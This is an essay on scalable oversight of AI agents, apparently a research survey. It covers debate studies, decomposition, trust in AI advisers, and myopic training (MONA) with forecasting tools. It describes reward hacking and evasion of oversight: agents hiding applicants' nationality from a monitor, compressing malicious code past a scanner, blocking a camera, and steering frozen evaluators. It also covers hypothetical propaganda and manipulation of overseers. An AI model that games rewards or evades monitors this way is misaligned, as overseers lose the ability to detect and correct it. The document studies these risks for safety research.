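Early results depended on whether the debaters had evidence to show. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants. With AI systems, they were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, partly because the AI debaters quoted much less useful evidence. Khan and colleagues used a similar design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and found that human judges were more accurate with AI debate than with consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested AI judges and found that debate did not consistently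 beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent test with people, collecting 507 judgements for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were not experts, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

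| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Individual people ended only 7.6 points above guessing, despite what looks like a large improvement. They had started below 50%, so some of the gain could have come from giving up false beliefs without acquiring true ones. (The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.) People's confidence helped predict whether they were right. When they were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% of their judgements were correct, though only 28% of judgements were that confident. An overseer could therefore give strong approval only when confident, but the agent would then get a weak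 signal most of the time.

Carro and colleagues also ran something close to a test of understanding, in which some people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one. If the debate had taught them about the topic, they should have done better on the related question. They scored 58.4%, almost the same as people who answered the question under debate, but the result was too noisy to rule out guessing.

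All of these debate experiments used questions whose answers somebody already knew. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) studied forecasts instead. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each forecast 202 questions from Metaculus, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised their own. When the models had the same background information, this reduced the error of their median forecast by about 4%. Three copies of one model gained nothing from the exercise, perhaps because they made the same mistakes. That suggests the owner should use different models for the two sides of a debate. But no weaker judge took part, so the study doesn't show whether an owner could tell which of two better-informed forecasters was right.

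Debate can help with the subscription only if the side with the better case has evidence the owner can verify. One debater could show how the main rival responded to the last three price cuts in the market, and the other could show that the rival has since changed owners, but neither can cite next year's sign-ups. If the result depends mostly on events that haven't happened, the more persuasive debater may win whichever side it is on. There may also be no true side to defend. If the plan has a 55% chance of paying off, "it will pay off" and "it won't" both describe the evidence poorly. The debaters should instead argue about the probability, or about which plan is better on average.

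Debate may also help less as the gap between judge and debaters grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes 2025 research on four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the system under oversight became stronger.

### Splitting the question

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed another approach, iterated amplification, in 2018. A person splits a question that is too hard into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the same answers that the person and assistants reached together, and use it to help with still harder questions. The approach works only if someone can answer the smallest questions reliably and the combined answers settle the original question.

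The owner might split the forecast of 50 new customers into how many people will see the offer, what share of them will visit the website, and what share of visitors will sign up. Records can help the owner judge each part. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that a related method helped weaker judges by reducing a complex disagreement to simpler points they could verify.

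Checking a simple point several times can greatly reduce the chance of accepting a false claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* measures a check's reliability by how often it passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim passes one check at most 30% of the time, and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. The owner could check why customers cancelled last year using the records, a survey, and phone calls to a few former customers. But nobody knows how often a check on the rival's future behaviour would pass a false claim, and three checks aren't independent if they all assume the rival will behave as it did last year.

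Splitting can hide errors as well as expose them. Suppose the forecast of 50 is the product of ten factors and the adviser has set each one 5% too high. No single factor would look unreasonable to the owner or to a critic, but together they inflate the forecast by about 63%. The true figure is about 31 a month, and the plan loses money. Researchers call a related problem in debate an "obfuscated argument", meaning a false argument with so many plausible steps that even an honest opponent can't find the faulty one. The owner can partly protect against this by comparing the total with what similar businesses achieved.

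The owner could also split the question by time, asking first whether 400 people will be on the new plan by month 3. Suppose the chance of that is 60%, the chance of being ahead after a year is 80% if it happens, and 20% if it doesn't. Then

chance of being ahead = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

In three months the owner will know whether the milestone forecast was good. But the 80% and the 20% are forecasts about the end of the year, and splitting the question does not let the owner check them any sooner. The method helps most when the link between the near event and the distant one is well understood, for example because many earlier plans passed or missed a similar milestone.

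People can disagree about the distant future mainly because they disagree about such links. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. One group put the chance at about 20% and the other at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the most important was whether AI systems would become able to copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. The groups' views did not converge. Both could follow the same near-term evidence and still expect very different outcomes.

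### Trust without feedback

Critiques and debates help only if people respond differently to good and bad advice. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by paying people for correct quiz answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The participants knew that their partner's input might not be helpful.

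People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Bad advice lowered accuracy slightly more than good advice raised it. If a similar adviser made its mistakes at random, it would have to be right more than about 55% of the time to help on average.

A third of the questions in the pool were short-range forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 would close higher on a given day. Claude had no answer to reveal for these, so it argued for or against the outcome it considered more likely. The accuracy figures combine these forecasts with trivia, so they don't show how well people resist bad advice about the future.

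An explanation from the adviser is not enough. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that explanations can make people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice, without improving the decisions that people and AI make together. An owner who has read a fluent explanation may feel as confident as the owner who checked the records, but be no better at spotting a mistake. Sources are more useful, since they have helped people reject incorrect answers from language models. Using several advisers may not help either, because people can feel pressure to conform when the advisers agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studies that pressure, notes that nobody has yet established a general way to make AI assistance reliably improve decisions.

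People can learn whom to trust if they find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions in a row with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right adviser 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, and the consistently right one did no better, at 38%.

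An overseer approving year-long plans is in the position of the people who didn't see the answers. If the agent proposes one action a day, the overseer will have approved or rejected hundreds before the first year-long forecast can be scored. The participants also had an advantage over the overseer, because a person could in principle work out their questions about physics, probability and logic unaided.

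### Why a good record may not carry over

The obvious remedy is to give overseers feedback on forecasts that resolve sooner. The owner could ask the adviser every week for next month's sign-ups and cancellations, score the answers, and trust its yearly forecasts only if the monthly ones are good. This would expose an adviser that is bad at everything, but it takes a fair number of forecasts. An adviser that picks the right one of two equally likely outcomes 60% of the time is hard to distinguish from random guessing until it has made about 100 predictions.

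A good record on monthly advice is weaker evidence of how well the adviser will do over a year, since it may be like the sales monitor, which helped mainly at short range. Next month's cancellations also depend mostly on habits already in the records, while next year's depend more on new rivals and new products.

The owner could record how the adviser's error grows as it forecasts further ahead, then extrapolate. Suppose its forecasts of customer numbers are off by 5% at one month and 10% at two. If the error grows by the same amount each month, it will reach 60% at twelve months. If it doubles each month, it will reach 160% by month six, and the forecasts will be useless well before the year ends. The two-month record fits both patterns. At month three, the error would be 15% under the first and 20% under the second, and the owner would need many forecasts to tell them apart.

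It is hard to find out how well short-range records predict long-range accuracy. In the 2022 tournament that compared superforecasters with specialists, only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025, all of them short-range, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Researchers could compare participants' accuracy on those 38 questions with their beliefs about the distant future, but could not yet check whether those beliefs were correct.

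A good track record can also make bad advice more dangerous. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some people received four pieces of advice and saw that each was correct. The same adviser then argued for a false answer and persuaded them significantly more often than chance. An AI adviser could create the same situation without intending to deceive, if its developers trained it on forecasts that resolve quickly. Its record on those would be excellent, and the owner would trust it most on the yearly forecasts that nobody had yet been able to score.

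## Does a more far-sighted overseer keep the safety of myopic training?

When the owner of the subscription business copies a forecast into an approval without understanding it, training reinforces the agent's action just as strongly as if the owner had understood it. But MONA's safety depends on that understanding. An agent that earns approval only for actions the overseer can see are useful has no reason to learn a scheme the overseer can't follow. A tool that predicts which actions will succeed, without showing why, could give the agent a reason to learn one, because the overseer might approve the steps without understanding them.

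### What the protection rests on

Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money using a computer and discovers that it can send people ransomware. Its developers scan all outgoing code. Under ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it, because this makes money without a penalty. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval unless the overseer can see how it helps. The overseer doesn't have to be suspicious of compression or know that it can defeat the scanner.

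Their Theorem 3.1 makes this precise with a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training counts for the action. Under ordinary training, such paths run through the whole future:

action → present state → later states → later rewards

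Training counts the later rewards, so the agent gains by controlling everything on the way to them. Under MONA, training counts only two rewards for the action, and the paths to them are short:

action → present state → immediate reward
action → present state → approval

The action still affects later states and rewards, but no arrow leads from them to the training objective, so the agent has no incentive to control them. The agent can still gain by making the action look good to the overseer.

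The theorem holds for the diagram that Farquhar and colleagues drew, and a tool can change the diagram. Suppose the owner simulates the coming year and bases approval on the simulated profit. There is now another path:

action → simulated later states → approval

The agent now has an incentive to steer the simulated year, and if the simulator is accurate, the same behavior will also steer the real year.

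There is some evidence that MONA changes what an agent gains from cheating, not just which strategies it tries. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues began training with an agent that always blocked the camera. Under MONA with perfect approval, the agent stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new agent needed.

Removing an incentive still doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent may take the first step of a hack because it looks useful for some unrelated reason, and then may stumble on the rest. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks, but acknowledge they can't prove that myopic training rules out any particular class of them. MONA also doesn't remove goals that an agent may have acquired elsewhere in its training.

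### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways an overseer could arrive at an approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Further down the list, approval depends more on what the agent's actions achieve.

| Where approval comes from | What the overseer can foresee | What protection is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan for finishing the job | Only what would help the overseer do the job | Least; tricks within one step remain |
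| The overseer's estimate of the action's value if the agent carries on | Also plans the overseer can judge but not carry out | Actions may look more useful than they are |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team | Also results that only the predictor can foresee | The predictor may foresee a hack's reward without objecting to the hack |
| The overseer finishing the job in a simulator or in reality | Where the overseer's own next steps lead | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
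| The agent finishing the job in a simulator | Where the agent's own plan leads | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| The agent finishing the job in reality | What actually happened | All of it; this is ordinary training |

Suppose the agent proposes a survey of everyone who has cancelled. An owner who approves only what would help the owner run the business alone might see little use in 10,000 answers. An owner who estimates the survey's value to the agent can consider that the agent will read them all. Farquhar and colleagues expect this kind of estimate to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. Estimating value this way extends foresight with little loss of safety, because the owner still has to see why the survey would help.

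The owner still makes that estimate when a critic points out an untested assumption or an adviser offers evidence that the owner checks. An owner who copies a forecast from a market, a team of superforecasters or an AI system has delegated the estimate to a stronger predictor. A simulated year in which nothing changes after the launch of the $12 plan is little different from a forecast. But if the agent makes further decisions inside the simulation, approval rewards its whole simulated plan, and most of MONA's benefit disappears.

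Whether MONA allows rewards based on test runs of software depends on which step is rewarded. In the experiment with tests, the researchers ran each program and rewarded the step that wrote it, which MONA allows because the reward is immediate. If they had used the program's score as approval for the tests written one step earlier, they would have carried an outcome back to an earlier action. An overseer does the same thing in simulation if it runs the agent's remaining work in a copy of the system and approves the first step according to the result.

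Nobody has tested the order of the whole list. Heath treats it as a conjecture and has tested a few points along it. Heath's learned approval produced no cheating, but Heath calculated it by subtracting the predicted probability of cheating from the predicted probability of good behaviour, so it depended on knowing in advance which trick to look for.

Delegation to a stronger predictor is particularly hard to place on the list, because the predictor could be a consultant who is barely better than the owner or a market that is almost never wrong. A perfect forecast of the measured reward reflects every hack that works in reality. A simulator omits some of them, because an agent can't learn from it to exploit real-world features that the simulator lacks. A very accurate market could therefore be more dangerous than a crude simulator, even though the market is higher on the list. Inaccuracy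 doesn't protect against hacking either, since in Camera Dropbox, agents with no approval cheated less than agents with very noisy approval.

### When rollouts brought the cheating back

Farquhar and colleagues tested one of the less safe constructions with invented loan applications. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized an application for a $5,000 loan, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its own summary. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized summaries that referred to it.

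The researchers gave the agent an incentive to use nationality, which predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's income and spending predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and an incorrect one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

In five runs of ordinary training, the agents scored above 0.4 while hardly ever triggering the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agents' scores fell sharply, so their summaries must have conveyed nationality in a form that the monitor missed. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. MONA training never passed the reward for the decision back to the summary, so an agent writing a summary gained nothing by hinting at nationality.

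The monitor seems to have contributed little. The team once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it favoured mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agents still behaved in much the same way. Lindner also told Filan that stronger training might let even a MONA agent pick up accidental traces of nationality when making its decision. The experiment is therefore better evidence that removing an incentive works than that the approval was far-sighted.

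The team then changed how it set the summary's approval. A frozen model, which training no longer altered, read each summary and made a decision, and that decision's score became the summary's approval. The agent quickly learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to take nationality into account without mentioning it, even though the agent could no longer coordinate with its later self. Changing an applicant's nationality once again changed the decisions.

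Another test suggests why freezing the model helped so little. The researchers gave summaries from ordinary training to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in training, the agent had only a small advantage over the frozen model, so its summaries were already influencing a reader that had never learned to cooperate with it. Later, the agent found a better strategy that worked only if it took part in both steps. Simulated customers are also frozen readers, so an agent might learn what influences them in the same way.

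Nobody inspected these rollouts before their scores were used as approval. An overseer who read the frozen model's decisions and asked what had caused them might have noticed the pattern, so the result is strongest as evidence against feeding a simulated score directly into training.

It also complicates the good results that Liang and colleagues got by showing evaluators the simulated consequences of a chatbot's advice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this method addresses flattery, which takes a single step, while their own rollouts brought back a two-step hack. They think it would be safer for future superhuman systems to keep approval separate from simulated outcomes and to reduce flattery in other ways, such as better oversight of single answers. That is reasonable when an agent's steps build on one another. But when a chatbot recommends a television, false claims within one answer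 are the more immediate problem, and simulating consequences greatly reduced the harm from those claims.

### Foreseeing the result but not the route

A prediction market could fail in the loan task even if every trader were honest. Farquhar and colleagues suppose that traders bet on the reward the agent will eventually receive. Some notice that a summary conveys the applicant's nationality and expect a high reward, so the price rises. The overseer sees this and approves the summary, without knowing that the expected reward comes from an unwanted strategy. The traders have no reason to object, because the market pays them for predicting the reward.

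The same thing could happen in the subscription business. Suppose the agent has two proposals for reducing cancellations. Rewriting the help pages would raise measured profit by $5,000 over the year. Simplifying the account menu would raise it by $12,000, but only $1,000 of that would come from a tidier menu. The other $11,000 would come from customers who stay subscribed because they can no longer find the cancellation page.

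| What the owner foresees | Approval for the help pages | Approval for the menu | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tidier menu | $5,000 | $1,000 | To rewrite the help pages |
| The market's profit forecast | $5,000 | $12,000 | To hide the cancellation page |
| The profit and where it comes from | $5,000 | Below zero | To rewrite the help pages |

Only a few traders need to understand the trick. If the price implies a gain of $1,000, anyone who knows the gain will be $12,000 can profit by buying until the price reflects it. Markets are good at forecasting because they can use knowledge that only a few people hold. But the owner receives only the price, and a trader who explained the trick early would lose the chance to buy cheaply.

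Filan worried about the case in the middle row, where the owner can foresee a plan's high reward but can't see what is wrong with the plan. This overseer is the dangerous one. An overseer who doesn't notice that a plan leads to reward hacking gives it no extra approval, and one who understands the hack rejects it. As an overseer's foresight improves, approval can therefore become less safe before it becomes safer.

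Lindner agreed with this description but thought both safe cases were more likely than the dangerous one in the middle. In that case, the overseer would have to be very good at predicting the future and still miss that the route to it was bad, and he couldn't think of a plausible way for that to happen. He accepted that a prediction market was an exception.

His reply is plausible for a person working alone, since someone who expects a new menu to raise profit has usually imagined how it would. But with a forecasting tool, an owner can learn in seconds that the menu will bring in $12,000 without having imagined any of the steps.

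Suppose, for illustration, that an unaided owner foresees the payoff of a hack 10% of the time and, having foreseen it, also recognizes the bad route 80% of the time. The chance of rewarding the hack is then

0.10 × 0.20 = 2%.

A tool that gives only a number might raise the chance of foreseeing the payoff to 90%. Some owners would investigate a surprisingly high number, so say that they discover the route 30% of the time. The chance of rewarding the hack becomes

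0.90 × 0.70 = 63%.

If the tool also explained its forecasts well enough for the owner to recognize 95% of bad routes, the chance would fall to 4.5%, still more than double the 2% without the tool. To get back to 2%, the owner could miss only about one bad route in 45, compared with one in five before. These numbers are invented, but in general, an overseer who can foresee more hacks succeeding has to understand more reliably why they succeed.

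Sometimes no overseer could foresee how a plan would achieve its result. Filan gave the example of an AI system that sets up another optimizer, which might be a program, a company or a person with instructions. The agent might propose paying an outside firm for every customer who stays. The owner can correctly predict that fewer people will cancel without knowing what the firm will do to keep them. Lindner replied that approving such a plan gives the outcome reward early, because the owner has approved in advance whatever achieves the result. He said that overseers have to avoid this but that the team had no general answer for how. Forbidding the agent to create optimizers would not be simple either, because even asking a friend for help creates one in a sense, as Filan noted.

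### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related problem in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). As Filan retold it to Lindner, an agent writes a book one paragraph at a time and receives approval for each. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue. That continuation contains pro-AI propaganda, and the overseer either falls for it or notices only that the book will sell. In both cases, the overseer gives the first paragraph more approval because of propaganda the agent hasn't written yet.

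Lindner accepted that a policy of this kind could be optimal even under myopic training, but argued that training would be unlikely to find it. Training changes an agent in small steps that each have to earn approval, whereas the objection seems to start with an agent that already makes long-term plans against its overseer.

Filan answered with a story in which small changes are enough to produce a hack. An AI system designs chemicals and happens to produce one that makes the overseer feel slightly woozy and content. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees giving a favourable rating in that state, and so gives one now. The next version is a little stronger. Filan called the story unrealistic, and Lindner said he had no reason to think it wouldn't work as told. They disagreed about how often a step that looks good now also happens to set up a later hack.

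Ngo also had a mathematical argument. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Whatever the approvals are, there is an ordinary reward that leads to the same choices:

reward = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in s′),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Ordinary training adds the discounted value of the best next action to this reward. That value is γ × (the highest M available in s′), so the two terms cancel and leave M(s, a). An agent trained on this reward over the whole task would therefore rank actions exactly as the approvals do.

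This shows that one-step training alone doesn't make approval safe, but it doesn't show that people would write such a reward. An owner who sets the reward equal to annual profit rewards every way of raising profit, including those the owner has never thought of, whereas an owner who judges proposals one at a time rewards only the benefits they foresee. MONA's protection comes from the overseer making those separate judgements. If a tool instead sets every approval equal to forecast profit, the approvals create the same incentives as the profit reward, and Ngo's objection holds.

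Ngo claimed more broadly that an overseer able to train a competitive agent would have to predict consequences so well that it would end up rewarding manipulation too. This argument applies most strongly to overseers who judge an action by simulating what would happen next. But an overseer can approve the survey of former customers without simulating any of the answers, because knowing why people leave helps a business keep them. Ngo's argument does not settle how much capability an agent can learn from approvals of this kind.

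Farquhar and colleagues also cite Ngo for another risk, that an agent trained myopically may learn to plan on its own. They accept this as one reason MONA offers no guarantee. They claim that training doesn't reward such an agent for setting up later hacks, but this holds only to the extent that approval is separate from outcomes.

### When a forecasting tool learned from outcomes

Most good forecasting tools learn from outcomes, but using one doesn't necessarily give the agent an outcome-based reward. Suppose a company trains a renewal model on old customer records and then freezes it. The model predicts that a cheaper plan will win back customers who left because of the price, and the owner can understand why. The outcomes used to train the model only made the owner better informed.

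The same model would be riskier if the records included businesses that had hidden their cancellation pages. It might learn that a certain kind of menu raises profit without representing the reason in a form anyone can read. An owner who copied its forecasts would pass that lesson on to the agent. This could happen even if the model had never encountered the agent and had no goals of its own, because the problem comes from accurately predicting the wrong quantity.

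Retraining the tool on the agent's own results is riskier still. Suppose the agent changes the menu in January and profit is higher by December. The tool's supplier adds this result to the training data, and the following year the tool predicts more profit from similar proposals. The owner approves them, and training reinforces them. The owner has followed MONA's rule, because the December profit never changed the approval for the January action. But a year later, similar actions earn more approval because of what the January action achieved.

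A standard reinforcement learning design works much like this. One component, the critic, learns from the agent's experience to predict later rewards, and training adjusts the agent according to those predictions. As a forecasting tool keeps learning from the agent's results, its predictions of the reward get closer to perfect, and training on approval based on them gets closer to ordinary training.

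People can make the same mistake without any tool. If an owner approves more menu changes because profit rose after each earlier one, the owner is also passing outcomes on to the agent. Learning from experience is safe to the extent that the owner finds out why profit rose before approving the next change.

The tool may have its own bad incentive if its forecasts affect the results. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies this problem in AI systems that only predict. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, normally rewards a forecaster for reporting the probability it believes. Suppose the $12 plan has a 50% chance of succeeding if the owner advertises it. An honest forecast of 50% gives an error of 0.25, while a forecast of 0% that stops the owner from advertising, so the plan fails, gives an error of zero. Training on such results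 would teach the tool to make pessimistic forecasts, and the agent would learn to avoid plans that need support.

Developers can avoid this by training the tool on past events, which its forecasts can't change. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests another remedy, putting forecasters in zero-sum competition. Neither remedy would stop an honest tool from correctly predicting that a hidden cancellation page will raise profit.

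### Restoring the protection

The owner could keep the tool independent of the agent by using a different model and not retraining it on the agent's results. This makes it harder for the agent and the tool to develop shared habits, and it prevents the year-long loop described above. But the tool would gradually become outdated, and the agent could still learn to influence it, as the agent in the loan experiment did with a frozen model. A separate model could give the tool a plain description of each proposal instead of the agent's own text. This would leave the agent fewer ways to affect a forecast through wording, but it could still choose proposals that the tool overrates.

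The owner could also ask for a forecast of something closer to what the owner wants, such as the result of an audit at the end of the year. Suppose that if the auditor discovers the hidden cancellation page, the menu counts as a loss of $5,000 instead of a gain of $12,000. If the auditor discovers it with probability c, the expected result is

12,000(1 − c) − 5,000c.

This falls below the $5,000 from the help pages only when c exceeds about 41%. A tool that predicts the auditor's mistakes would still favour hacks that auditors tend to miss. The remedy therefore depends on somebody eventually detecting the hack, a requirement that MONA was meant to remove.

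Forecasting how a result comes about, as well as the result itself, addresses Filan's middle case more directly. A month-by-month rollout might show that as many customers were trying to leave as before but fewer were succeeding. Lindner suggested that an overseer who watched a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it would be more suspicious than one who gave a rating after really taking it. This works only if the simulator includes the relevant steps and the overseer looks at them, since a simulator that tracks only the number of customers would make the menu look successful.

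A stricter rule would set approval at the tool's forecast or the gain that the owner can explain, whichever is smaller. The tool could then lower an estimate freely but could raise it only by giving a reason that the owner accepted. In the example, the menu would receive $1,000 instead of $12,000, while the help pages would keep their $5,000.

Even this rule lets some outcome information through. Suppose the owner wrongly believes that a tidier menu will bring in $4,000 by itself. The tool predicts $12,000 because of the hidden page, so it leaves the mistaken $4,000 estimate alone. If it also correctly lowers the estimate for the help pages from $5,000 to $3,000, the dishonest menu proposal beats the honest help-page proposal because the hidden page would work.

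Requiring reasons also gives the agent something new to exploit. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain its action before receiving approval, but warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because a misleading explanation may earn approval. The rule depends on the overseer's ability to reject bad reasons, which is weakest for distant events. The rule also gives little credit to a good plan whose benefits the owner can't follow. If the agent discovered an honest change that would raise profit by $12,000, but the owner could account for only $1,000 of it, training would still favour the help pages.

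## When does training on outcomes learn what an assisted overseer misses?

Outcome-based training could find an honest change worth $12,000 even if the owner could account for only $1,000 of it. If businesses that made the change earned more, training would credit the extra profit to the change, whether or not anyone understood where the profit came from. An agent trained on approval would miss the change. How much such an agent misses overall depends on how good approval can become and how many outcomes a developer could collect instead.

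### One step better than the expert

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA leads to perfect play when the approval comes from a perfect player. They call this an existence proof, since no real overseer knows that much.

They also prove a result about an expert who is good but not perfect. Let V(s) be the total reward the expert would collect on average from situation s onwards. The approval for an action is the average V of the situations it could lead to. MONA then picks the action with the highest

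Q(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + the average of V(s′),

where s′ is the next situation. Q is the total reward if the agent takes this one action and the expert does everything afterwards. The expert's usual action is among the options, and its Q is simply V(s), so the best option must be worth at least that much. The agent chooses this way at every step, and each swap of an expert's action for a better one keeps the total the same or raises it. Over the whole task, the agent therefore does at least as well as the expert.

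Reinforcement learning textbooks call this policy improvement. Farquhar and colleagues compare it with imitation, in which an agent copies an expert and can at best match them. Imitation is a "0-step" improvement and MONA is a one-step improvement. With ideal approval, the expert is already perfect, so MONA's step can't improve on them.

The guarantee requires the exact V, but experts can misjudge how well they would do. If approval is off by up to ε for each action, the agent may pick an action that is 2ε worse than the expert's usual one, because the expert overrated the first by ε and underrated the second by ε. Over T steps, the loss can reach 2εT. An expert who misjudges each of 50 decisions by up to $100 could, in the worst case, train an agent that earns $10,000 less than the expert would.

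Farquhar and colleagues prove only a single step of improvement. The standard theory suggests that developers could repeat it by giving the overseer each newly trained agent as an assistant, but this is an inference that they did not test. For example, a plan might have three actions that each cost $1,000: redesign the sign-up page, launch a cheaper product, and start a referral scheme. The referral scheme brings in $10,000, but only if the other two are in place. The owner would never do any of them. The table gives the value of each action compared with stopping, depending on which person or agent the overseer assumes will carry on afterwards.

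| Who carries on afterwards | Redesign | Launch | Referral scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$9,000 |
| The first trained agent | −$1,000 | +$8,000 | +$9,000 |
| The second trained agent | +$7,000 | +$8,000 | +$9,000 |

At first the redesign looks like a waste, since the owner would do nothing with it. Only the referral scheme looks worthwhile, so the first agent learns to start it when everything else is ready. An overseer who knows this can see that launching the product is now worth $8,000, and the second agent learns to launch. The third agent learns the whole plan. In general, k rounds are enough to make the agent's last k steps optimal, so a task of T steps needs at most T rounds.

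Developers would face two practical obstacles. First, the initial agent never redesigns the page, so it never reaches the point where the referral scheme would help, and developers would have to start some attempts there. Second, the overseer has to know how well each new agent would carry on. The easiest way to find out is to let the agent act and measure the results, but approval based on those measurements is close to an outcome-based reward. If the overseer has to understand the agent's plans instead, improvement stops once the plans become too hard to judge.

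### How many outcomes it takes

One business's profit after one launch is poor evidence about the plan, because luck can easily affect profit more than the plan does. Outcome-based training reduces this problem by averaging over many attempts. Each good result makes the agent slightly more likely to repeat what it did beforehand. The effects of luck are random and mostly cancel out over many attempts, while the effects of a real advantage add up.

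Suppose the overseer misjudges the difference between two actions by b, and makes the same mistake however often anyone asks. Let σ be the typical spread in outcomes due to luck. The average of n outcomes is typically off by σ/√n. Comparing two actions takes two averages, so the estimated difference is typically off by

σ√(2/n).

This is smaller than b when

n > 2(σ/b)².

If luck typically shifts profit by $10,000 and the overseer misjudges the comparison by $1,000, then σ/b is 10, and outcomes become more accurate than approval after 200 attempts at each action. If an AI forecast halves the overseer's mistake, it takes 800 attempts. Halving the mistake always quadruples the number of attempts needed, so even moderate help for the overseer means that outcomes need much more data to be more accurate than approval.

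Kenton and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems gives a rough idea of how much assistance might help. Their critic closed about 45% of the gap in accuracy between training on a judge's verdicts and training on true answers. That gap isn't the same as b, but if assistance reduced b by 45%, the number of attempts would rise from 200 to about 660.

Outcome-based training has an advantage only where the overseer's mistake is large enough to reverse the ranking of the options. Suppose a new plan is really $3,000 better than the old one. An overseer who underrates it by $1,000 still thinks it is $2,000 better and approves it, so collecting outcomes wouldn't improve the choice. If the new plan is only $500 better, the same overseer thinks it is $500 worse and rejects it every time. Choosing by outcomes would pick the new plan about 69% of the time after 200 attempts at each, 84% after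 800 and 98% after 3,200.

The cost of those attempts depends mostly on how long each one takes.

| | Ten-minute coding task | One-year business decision |
|---|---|---|
| 200 attempts at each of two actions, one after another | 67 hours | 400 years |
| 800 attempts at each, one after another | 11 days | 1,600 years |
| 200 attempts at each, all at once | 10 minutes | 1 year |
| Ten rounds of the previous row | 100 minutes | 10 years |

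A developer can run 400 copies of a coding task at once. The owner of a single business can't do anything similar, but a platform that hosts thousands of online shops could try the cheap plan in 200 of them and have a result in a year. The shops would differ, which increases σ, and the result would apply to an average shop.

The last row matters because outcome-based training needs repeated rounds. The agent behaves differently after each update, so each round needs new outcomes. Over ten years, customers and competitors would change too, and the early results might no longer apply.

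A developer can also save the state of a program and try both actions from exactly the same point, which a business can't do. If 90% of the variance due to luck is common to both attempts, it cancels in the comparison, and the number needed falls from 200 to 20.

Longer tasks also bring more luck. If each of the T steps after an action adds an independent spread of s, then σ is s√T, and

n > 2T(s/b)².

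Doubling the number of steps doubles the number of attempts. Each attempt also takes twice as long, so the total time quadruples. Neural networks reduce this time somewhat because they generalize. A lesson about one customer's cancellation may apply to thousands of other customers, so the attempts don't all have to start from the same situation.

### What averaging cannot fix

Averaging removes luck, but it doesn't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. Let m be the difference between the measured advantage of an action and the advantage people actually care about. The typical error of the outcomes is then √(m² + 2σ²/n), which is smaller than b only if m is smaller than b and

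n > 2σ² / (b² − m²).

With σ at $10,000, b at $1,000 and m at $800, this takes about 556 attempts instead of 200. If assistance reduces b to $500, no number of attempts is enough. Better forecasts can therefore increase the number of attempts needed, and they can also make approval permanently more accurate than outcomes, as long as the overseer judges what people care about and doesn't just predict the measured reward.

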